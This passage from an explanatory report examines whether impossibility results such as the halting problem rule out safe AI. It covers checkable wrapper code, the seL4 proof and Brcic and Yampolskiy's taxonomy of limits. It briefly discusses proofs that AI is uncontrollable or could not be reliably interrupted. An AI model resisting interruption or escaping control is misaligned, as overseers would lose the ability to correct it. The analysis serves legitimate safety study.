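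Engineers can also design a system to be easy to check. Suppose a neural network with a trillion weights controls the heating of a building, and a few lines of ordinary code stand between the network and the boiler. The code waits one second for the network's answer and uses 18°C if none arrives. It raises any setting below 15°C to 15°C and lowers any above 25°C to 25°C. Anyone who reads this code can prove that the boiler never receives a setting outside that range, even if the network is incomprehensible or never stops. The proof assumes that the hardware works and that the network has no other way to reach the boiler. Much larger proofs are possible. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires.

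The argument from the halting problem assumes that people must be able to judge every possible program before they can be safe from the one they run. This assumption fails when they can choose what to run. Defining safety precisely and keeping the system useful are harder problems. "Between 15 and 25 degrees" is easy to state precisely, but nobody has a comparable definition of harmlessness for an agent that writes software and sends messages, and restricting such an agent to a few safe outputs would make it much less useful. AI agents that write millions of lines of checked proof may make verification far easier, but they would still need a precise statement to prove. If an AI system can write and run arbitrary new programs, the theorem does apply to any attempt to screen all of them without error.

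### Other impossibility results

The halting problem is only one source of such results. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort several dozen of them into five types:

| Type | Why something is impossible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Some truths are beyond any proof or procedure | Rice's theorem |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same data | Limits on inferring preferences |
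| Induction | Limited experience fits many different rules | The no-free-lunch theorems |
| Trade-offs | Several requirements conflict | Some definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once |
| Intractability | The work needs too much time or memory | Some things take too much computation to learn |

The theorem about preferences is relevant to the dispute over human values. Someone who loses at chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and do so skillfully. The moves fit both descriptions, and observing more of them does not help. A learner can tell the two apart only by assuming something about how people make mistakes. A language model that judges human values well must therefore have relied on such assumptions, and the theorem gives a reason to ask whether they still hold in unfamiliar situations.

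The results also differ in strength. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark most of those on their list as proved, but note that the proof that AI is uncontrollable holds "under degenerate conditions", meaning extreme special cases. They count the claim that people could not reliably interrupt an AI system as unproved except under limited assumptions. They also question what "superhuman" means in the proof that superhuman AI is unpredictable. They warn that some theorems are too specific, or carry unstated assumptions that limit their use. Those assumptions are what this report calls scope premises, and a system designed differently may not satisfy them.

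They conclude that the first type rules out "100%-guarantees for security", which is much weaker than proving that AI will be unsafe. Engineers have no absolute guarantee for bridges or aircraft either, and rely on safety margins, inspections and what they learn from accidents. The comparison is less reassuring for an AI system whose first serious failure might be impossible to repair.
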